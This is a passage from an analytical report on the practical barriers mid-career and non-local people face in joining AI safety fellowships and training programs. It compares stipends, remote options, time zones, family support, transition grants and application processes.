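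Scholars World, a scholarship listing site, lists the pay as $3,850 a week for 40 hours of work. It also reports that OpenAI preferred fellows to be in Berkeley so they could meet their mentors. A remote fellow keeps their home and family routine but cannot keep their job. OpenAI promised decisions by 25 July, 51 days before the start, which is too late for someone who must give three months' notice.

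AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* advertised eight weeks of full-time, fully remote research with a $12,000 stipend. A research manager works with each team every day, which may replace some of the help fellows would get from colleagues in an office. The program was open to people at any career stage but had only six places.

### The cost in evenings and weekends

The programs that pay participants expect full-time work, while the part-time ones mostly pay nothing:

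| Program | Time in person | Weekly hours | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARA, 2025 | Saturdays in the participant's city | About 11 | 14 weeks | None |
| SPAR | None | 5–20 | 3 months | None as standard |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | None | 10 | 3 months | None listed |
| MARS, summer 2026 | One week in England | 8–15 or more | 8–10 weeks after the in-person week | None, but expenses covered |
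| LawAI, winter 2027, if remote | One week in Cambridge | Full-time | 10 weeks | £1,000 a week |
| OpenAI, 2026–27, if remote | None | 40 | 21 weeks | $3,850 a week |
| AIAF, 2026 | None | Full-time | 8 weeks | $12,000 |

People who can leave their job but not their city can consider the last three options, while those who can leave neither usually have to work unpaid in the evenings. Anyone who needs both pay and short hours would need a special arrangement, such as the half-time places at MATS for exceptionally strong candidates.

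Unpaid part-time programs take up valuable time even when participants keep their salaries. Taking part in SPAR or AI Safety Camp for ten hours a week over 13 weeks would take 130 hours, worth £5,200 to the hypothetical parent if they valued their time at £40 an hour. Pivotal's nine-week fellowship would leave the same parent £7,500 short after lost salary and extra costs.

The remote program is therefore worthwhile if the parent values its mentorship, contacts and other intangible benefits at more than £5,200, compared with £7,500 for the fellowship. However, these benefits may be worth less to them in a remote program. If they value the fellowship's intangible benefits at £10,000 and the remote program's at £5,000, the fellowship would leave them £2,500 better off and the remote program £200 worse off.

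The £7,500 is cash, while the £5,200 is a value placed on free time, so a parent with no savings can take part in SPAR and still pay the mortgage. However, a parent with only four spare hours a week could not meet SPAR's minimum of five.

Part-time hours may also limit what people can achieve. Three months of SPAR at 10 hours a week comes to about 130 hours of work, while a MATS fellow works 480 hours in 12 weeks. A part-time participant may need most of the program to learn the tools and read earlier research, so continuing after the official end matters more to them. SPAR allows this, and many mentors and mentees do continue, but the extra months are usually also unpaid.

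### Time zones

A remote participant can work from home but still has to join meetings with a mentor who may live on the other side of the world. The table shows the time in Nairobi and Sydney when a mentor in California holds a meeting. The times vary because California and Sydney put their clocks forward at opposite times of year and Nairobi never does.

| California | Nairobi, January | Nairobi, July | Sydney, January | Sydney, July |
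|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 a.m. | 6:00 p.m. | 5:00 p.m. | 2:00 a.m. next day | Midnight |
| 9:00 a.m. | 8:00 p.m. | 7:00 p.m. | 4:00 a.m. next day | 2:00 a.m. next day |
| Noon | 11:00 p.m. | 10:00 p.m. | 7:00 a.m. next day | 5:00 a.m. next day |
| 2:00 p.m. | 1:00 a.m. next day | Midnight | 9:00 a.m. next day | 7:00 a.m. next day |
| 4:00 p.m. | 3:00 a.m. next day | 2:00 a.m. next day | 11:00 a.m. next day | 9:00 a.m. next day |

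A full-time fellow in Sydney can schedule time with a mentor in California more easily than a fellow in Nairobi can, even though the time difference is larger. The mentor's afternoon is the next morning in Sydney, so their working days overlap by about three hours in January and one in July. The exception is Friday afternoon in California, when it is already Saturday in Sydney. In Nairobi, the fellow's working day ends before the mentor's begins.

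The best meeting time also depends on the fellow's other commitments. An 8:00 p.m. meeting might suit a software engineer in Nairobi with a day job, but a parent might be putting children to bed then. An engineer in Sydney with a day job would probably prefer 7:00 a.m., before work, when a parent might be getting children ready for school.

The local time of a weekly meeting can also change during a single round. SPAR's spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May. If a mentor in California met a mentee in Sydney at 2:00 p.m. California time every week, the call began at 9:00 a.m. in Sydney in February, 8:00 a.m. after California's clocks changed in March, and 7:00 a.m. after Sydney's changed in April. A mentee who had agreed to meet during work hours might have ended up meeting before work.

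Choosing a mentor in a nearby time zone solves much of this. Nairobi is two or three hours ahead of London, depending on the time of year, so people in the two cities share most of a working day. Programs with mentors in many countries can make such matches, but they would need to tell applicants where each mentor is based and what hours they work. Otherwise an applicant may spend an evening answering application questions for a project whose meetings they could never attend.

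Group events are harder to reschedule than weekly calls. According to its timetable, a SPAR Demo Day ran on a Saturday in December from 8:00 a.m. to 1:00 p.m. Pacific time, which was 7:00 p.m. to midnight in Nairobi and 3:00 a.m. to 8:00 a.m. on Sunday in Sydney. In Sydney time, the poster presentations ran from 4:00 to 5:30 a.m., and a careers session for SPAR participants began at 6:30 a.m. The people with the fewest local contacts therefore had the worst hours for meeting employers. A second, shorter session 12 hours later would suit Asia and Australia better, if enough employers were willing to attend.

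TARA avoids most of these problems by having its staff work the awkward hours. Its teaching assistants can live anywhere but must be available on Saturdays, local time, for the cities they teach, which TARA groups by time zone. An assistant in Europe might have to work through the night, but they chose the job and are paid for it.

#### Limits on where remote fellows can live

Legal rules can limit who can join a remote program more than time zones do. Anthropic's remote places, for example, are open only to people in the United States, Britain and Canada.

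Programs that pay their participants are more likely to limit applicants by country. SPAR, which does not pay most of its mentees, lists no country requirement in its eligibility rules. Many of the remote places open to people in poorer countries may therefore be unpaid, although people there often need a stipend most. There are exceptions, such as LawAI, which welcomes applicants from every country, and OpenAI's fellowship, which Scholars World lists as open worldwide.

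### Whether remote experience counts for less

For people who cannot move, a remote program may still help with their next application. In *How to get into MATS*, MATS advises applicants to gain research experience through programs such as SPAR, and TARA's graduates have gone on to SPAR and LASR Labs. Remote experience does not disqualify anyone, but neither fact shows whether it counts as much as the same amount of time in an office.

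MATS found that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than other kinds of reference. Analyses of its admissions also found that an applicant's publication record was one of the more consistent predictors of later mentor ratings. Remote participants can earn both a reference and a publication, as many SPAR mentors work at AI safety organisations and SPAR reports that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints. A checklist of applicants' previous AI safety activities seemed to add little, so attending a program may matter less than finishing a project there and impressing a mentor.

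A mentor who sees someone for an hour a week may have less to say in a reference than one who shares an office with them. Remote participants also miss the unplanned meetings where people hear about jobs. TARA's Saturday sessions replace only the meetings with other learners.

MATS may already have the data to compare in-person and remote work directly. In 2024, it split the 36 fellows in its four-month extension between London, Berkeley and remote work. It reported that 75% of them published their results in some form, but this figure combines all three groups. Separate figures would help, although all the fellows had already completed the main program, so the remote ones had probably made contacts in person.

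Kairos runs SPAR remotely, but it considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to move people who have already encountered AI safety into full-time work. It expected to hold six between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people, and plans others for mid-career professionals. Kairos has not published a comparison with remote participants, and people who travel to a workshop may already be close to changing careers. But a workshop takes days rather than months, so many people who couldn't spend a season in Berkeley could attend one.

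## Changes to pay, grants and application forms

In-person programs can still make it easier to apply and attend. Since 2023, AI safety organisations have raised stipends, funded career changes directly and rewritten their application forms. One event's organisers replaced applications with invitations.

### Stipends since 2023

MATS cut full-time pay from about $6,400 a month to $4,800 after summer 2023, before eventually raising it. In a later report on its alumni, MATS gave $4,800 as the summer 2023 figure, but this appears to be the rate after the cut.

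LASR Labs kept its stipend at £11,000 for about two years. Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, advertised that amount to a mailing list for women in machine learning, and the summer 2026 program still paid it.

The table shows weekly pay. The last column gives a rough estimate in January 2027 prices, assuming prices rose by 3% a year in both countries.

| Program and round | Stipend | Per week | Per week in January 2027 prices |
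|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023 | $40 an hour | $1,600 | $1,770 |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | $30 an hour | $1,200 | $1,310 |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | $12,000 | $1,200 | $1,270 |
| MATS, summer 2025 | $12,000 | $1,200 | $1,250 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $15,000 | $1,250 | $1,270 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | $1,250 | $1,260 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $19,200 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| LASR Labs, October 2024 call | £11,000 | £850 | £900 |
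| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | £11,000 | £850 | £860 |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | £15,000 | £1,150 | £1,150 |

The two $12,000 stipends also covered a training phase before the ten weeks of research, so the true weekly rate may have been lower. For autumn 2026, the table counts a month as four weeks, as MATS does for winter 2027.

On these assumptions, MATS's winter 2027 stipend is worth about 10% less in real terms than its summer 2023 stipend, but more than any in between. LASR Labs' stipend has risen by about 28% in real terms since 2024.

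MATS based its 2023 cut on a survey of alumni. The minimum they would have accepted averaged $2,160 a month. This included the 35% who would have taken part for nothing; the average among the rest was $3,486. MATS chose $4,800 because 85% of the alumni surveyed would have accepted it, though the other 15% would have wanted more.

MATS estimated that cutting its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let it accept about 18 more people, in a cohort of 63. This estimate seems to leave out the housing and desk each extra fellow needs. The budget that pays 63 people $30 an hour would pay 47 people $40 an hour, so the stipend savings alone would fund 16 more people. MATS had heard of one person who did not apply because of the lower stipend, and it expected to lose some people whatever rate it chose. One former fellow who would have come unpaid still valued the stipend as a sign that the program wanted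 people with other options.

MATS still had enough applicants at the lower rate, with 429 for winter 2023–24 and 2,203 for summer 2026, when the stipend was worth slightly less in real terms. Interest in AI safety grew rapidly over the same period, so these totals cannot show whether the cut changed who applied. Some people with good salary prospects still came at $30 an hour, since 21% of the winter 2023–24 fellows said they might otherwise have worked at a technology company outside AI safety.

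Neither program has published figures on its applicants before and after a pay change. Both closed applications for winter 2027 in September 2026, so they could already check whether the higher stipends attracted more experienced people.

#### Comparison with a mid-career salary

MATS's winter 2027 stipend is equivalent to about $83,000 a year, and LASR Labs' stipend is equivalent to £60,000 a year. A software engineer earning $200,000 in the Bay Area would receive about 42% of their usual pay from MATS, plus housing and weekday meals. One earning £90,000 in London would receive two-thirds of their usual pay from LASR Labs, plus food. These salaries are examples, not city averages.

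Anthropic's fellowship comes much closer to replacing a mid-career salary. It offered its mid-2026 cohorts $3,850 a week in the United States and £2,310 a week in Britain, equivalent to about $200,000 and £120,000 a year.

Raising everyone's pay is expensive, and most of the money goes to people who would have come anyway. The increase from $1,250 to $1,600 a week adds $4,200 per fellow over 12 weeks, or about $500,000 for a cohort of 120, the size of MATS's summer 2026 program. The same money would have paid for about 33 more stipends at the old rate, though not for those fellows' housing or mentors.

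MATS could instead have kept the old stipend and topped it up for people who would lose the most income. Matching a $200,000 salary for ten fellows would have cost about $310,000. Pivotal already does something similar on a small scale by paying senior fellows £2,000 more. But fellows may resent earning less than a colleague for the same work, and a program that asks applicants about their salaries may be tempted to choose those who need smaller top-ups.

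### Support for families

No in-person AI safety program appears to advertise payments for childcare, dependants' travel or family housing. The closest is a relocation payment from LawAI, which gives fellows £7,000 if they move to Cambridge for its ten-week winter 2027 program, on top of £1,000 a week. Parents could put the relocation payment towards a flat large enough for their children, but that would leave little for full-time childcare.

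Some fellowships in other fields provide for families more explicitly. The University of Chicago's *Fellowship Guide for Students with Children* (2025) includes an archaeological research fellowship in Jerusalem that lets recipients spend their stipend on flights, childcare and family support. Another, for doctoral research in several countries, allows fellows to travel with dependants. These terms cost the funder little, because they mainly let fellows spend an existing stipend on their families. AI safety stipends are usually just as flexible, but mentioning children may reassure parents.

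A childcare payment would cost much less than a general pay rise, because few fellows would need it. If six of MATS's 120 fellows had children and each parent received $10,000, the payments would total $60,000, about an eighth of the cost of the pay rise. MATS already budgets more for each fellow's computing than for their stipend, with up to $8,000 a month in non-technical streams and up to $16,000 in technical ones. It could therefore probably afford $10,000 per parent, although donors may have earmarked the computing money.

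A program could reimburse fellows for any care they have to replace while away, since a payment for parents alone would miss people who look after a disabled or elderly adult. The program would also need to keep these costs out of individual mentors' budgets, because a mentor who had to pay for a fellow's childcare would have a reason to choose someone without children.

### Transition grants

BlueDot, a British organisation that runs introductory courses in AI safety, offers *Career Transition Grants* of $20,000 to $200,000. Each grant pays for a set period of full-time work on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. For an engineer who earns $150,000 a year, the average grant would replace five months' salary.

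Recipients of BlueDot's grants might use the money to do a research project, learn a skill they lack or test a possible career. They don't have to relocate or join a program. BlueDot generally doesn't fund master's degrees or doctorates. It asks recipients for weekly progress updates, regular conversations and a final report, and anyone who finds a full-time job returns the unspent money.

Applicants need to show four things:

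- They have already taken concrete steps, such as research, writing or comparable work in another field.
- The money would make the move faster, more ambitious or more likely, although it need not be impossible without a grant.
- They can set priorities and change course when a plan fails.
- Their work could plausibly help reduce catastrophic risks.

The form takes about 45 minutes. BlueDot may then look at a work sample, ask a further question, or consult an expert or referee before interviewing the most promising applicants. It usually decides in about two weeks, so an applicant could know the result before resigning from a job.

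These grants address one of the main financial risks for mid-career people, having no income while they look for work after a short program. They may also help people attend unpaid programs. BlueDot's Rapid Grants, for requests under $20,000, can cover living costs, so a parent could ask for one to pay the mortgage during five weeks at ARENA.

The grants do not help people who need to keep their jobs, because recipients cannot hold even a part-time role. They also do not provide employment protections, and recipients must work out their own tax. The requirement for recent action favours people with free time. A parent with four spare hours a week would need almost six months to complete a 100-hour project, though BlueDot also accepts evidence from an applicant's existing career.

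BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China, Russia, Iran, Myanmar and Venezuela. India and China together have more than a third of the world's population. Sanctions probably explain some of the list. India is not under broad sanctions, but its rules on foreign donations may be the obstacle. The restriction depends on where the money goes, so an Indian citizen living in London may still qualify. The imagined engineer in Bangalore would not qualify, and she could not meet the full-time requirement either. People in Nigeria and Kenya can apply, although they cannot take up Anthropic's remote places from home.

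BlueDot has not published how many people applied, how many recipients had long careers or dependants, or how many went on to work in the field. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has also offered transition grants. The writer who objected to asking mid-career people to quit for a three-month fellowship likes BlueDot's grants, but thinks they work best alongside something that first draws people into the field, since someone who has never considered AI safety will not look for a grant to move into it.

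### Shorter and staged applications

After publishing its calculator, Pivotal shortened its application form because the results showed how much of a burden application time is for many people. Pivotal now expects each mentor's section to take 15 to 30 minutes instead of up to 90, on top of about an hour for the main form. Someone applying to two mentors should need at most about two hours, down from as many as four.

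Employees and carers probably gain most from a shorter application form, because they have the fewest spare hours. But with fewer answers to read, reviewers may rely more on degrees and former employers, which could hurt people from unfamiliar careers. Pivotal tried to cut only questions it could do without, but has not published a test of whether it succeeded, or figures on applicants before and after the change. It could test this by hiding the discarded questions and their answers in old applications and checking whether reviewers would still shortlist the same people.

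In the same round, Pivotal offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended an applicant it later accepted. This could reach capable people who would never have seen the advert, but only if they know someone who follows the field.

MATS has changed its application process more. For winter 2023–24, most mentors set their own demanding questions and tasks. MATS accepted that these would discourage some promising people, because it had too little funding and mentor time to admit every good applicant. It now reviews applications centrally before mentors see them. For winter 2027, MATS gave coding assessments only to applicants for empirical research who had passed the general application, and contacted referees only for selected candidates.

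Giving tests in stages saves time for applicants who are eliminated early. If MATS gave a hypothetical four-hour test only to the 804 summer 2026 applicants who reached the stream stage, instead of to all 2,203, the other 1,399 would save about 5,600 hours in total. Successful applicants would save no time and would have to meet several deadlines instead of one.

The benefit of staging also depends on keeping the first stage short. MATS's form became longer again for winter 2027, especially for people who chose several tracks. An early cut can also reject people before they take the test that would have shown their strengths. Applicants from earlier 2026 rounds could fill in part of the new form automatically, which helps people who already tend to do better than first-time applicants. MATS has not reported whether staging changed who applied or how many gave up.

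### Invitations and short workshops

Praxis, a weekend event in Berkeley in August 2026, had no application process. The organisers searched the results of debating competitions and invited some of the most successful debaters of the past two decades. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, 40 people were due to attend, including 20 national champions from 2009 to 2026. They received some reading in advance and heard talks by people working in the field. Afterwards, the organisers helped interested attendees apply for programs and jobs.

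An invitation spares people the effort of applying and shows those with established careers that the field wants them. Organisers can invite only people they can find, though. They can find strong debaters, mathematicians and programmers through public competition rankings, but there are no such rankings for nurses or hospital managers. Competition results also favour people who had the time and money to compete when they were young. One commenter on a proposal for more events of this kind worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to follow the wrong strategy.

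The organisers do not appear to have published any results. Because they know whom they invited, they could count the people who declined and ask them why, which would give them information that ordinary programs lack. A fellowship that invited 100 experienced engineers could find out how many declined because of pay, family or location, although some would have declined on any terms.

Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in Berkeley in September 2026, took applications from mid-career and senior professionals and covered participants' travel, meals and accommodation. In their announcement, the organisers listed a lack of contacts, free time and financial security among the barriers these professionals face. They also argued that rejections in AI safety tend to be correlated, because employers look for similar signs of familiarity with the field. Someone who resigns and applies for ten jobs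 is therefore less likely to get one than if the ten decisions were independent.

The workshop received more than 700 applications. Many experienced people are evidently willing to apply when the commitment is a long weekend and someone else pays. But many may have wanted jobs in management, law or communications, so the total does not show how many would take up research if fellowships had easier terms.

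The workshop's selection process may have restored some of the barriers it aimed to reduce. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob Brinton, one of the organisers, reports that they interviewed nearly everyone who clearly explained the field's priorities, and that most unsuccessful applicants had not learned them. The organisers also gave credit for sacrifices that showed commitment, such as taking time off work to study, which would be hard for a parent without savings. However, Brinton doubts that learning the priorities takes very long, and the organisers had good reason to want participants who could use the weekend well.

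Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared directory where hiring managers and program staff can search for promising people who have applied to or taken part in AI safety programs and agreed to share their data. MATS and Constellation are involved in an early pilot. A program could use the directory to find a strong applicant who narrowly missed a place elsewhere. It leaves out people who have never applied to a program. If organisations also share low scores, one poor application could affect several later decisions about the same person.

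### Cost and reach

These measures differ greatly in what they cost and how many people they affect:

| Measure | Main barrier | Cost | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS's pay rise | Low pay | About $500,000 per cohort | About 120 fellows |
| LawAI's relocation payment | Relocation | £7,000 per fellow who moves | Fellows moving to Cambridge |
| BlueDot's transition grants | Lost income | About $63,000 each | 84 grants so far |
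| Pivotal's shorter form | Application time | Less information for reviewers | About 830 applicants |
| MATS's staged tests | Application time | More rounds to run | About 2,200 applicants |
| Praxis | Applying, and unfamiliarity with the field | Not published | 40 guests |
| Lateral Workshop | Few contacts, and unfamiliarity with the field | Not published | More than 700 applicants, but fewer places |

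Pivotal has about 25 places and an acceptance rate of 3%, so it gets an estimated 830 applicants per round. If the new form saves each of them an hour, it saves about 830 hours per round, at almost no expense to Pivotal. The MATS pay rise gives 120 people in one cohort an extra $4,200 each, and many of them did not need it to attend. The same money would pay for about eight average BlueDot grants, and each recipient could spend months changing careers without leaving home.

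A shorter application form is the cheapest way to help people who can afford to attend, but those who can't need money for care or lost income before a shorter form can help them. None of these measures provides a visa, and only BlueDot's grants let people who cannot travel take part.
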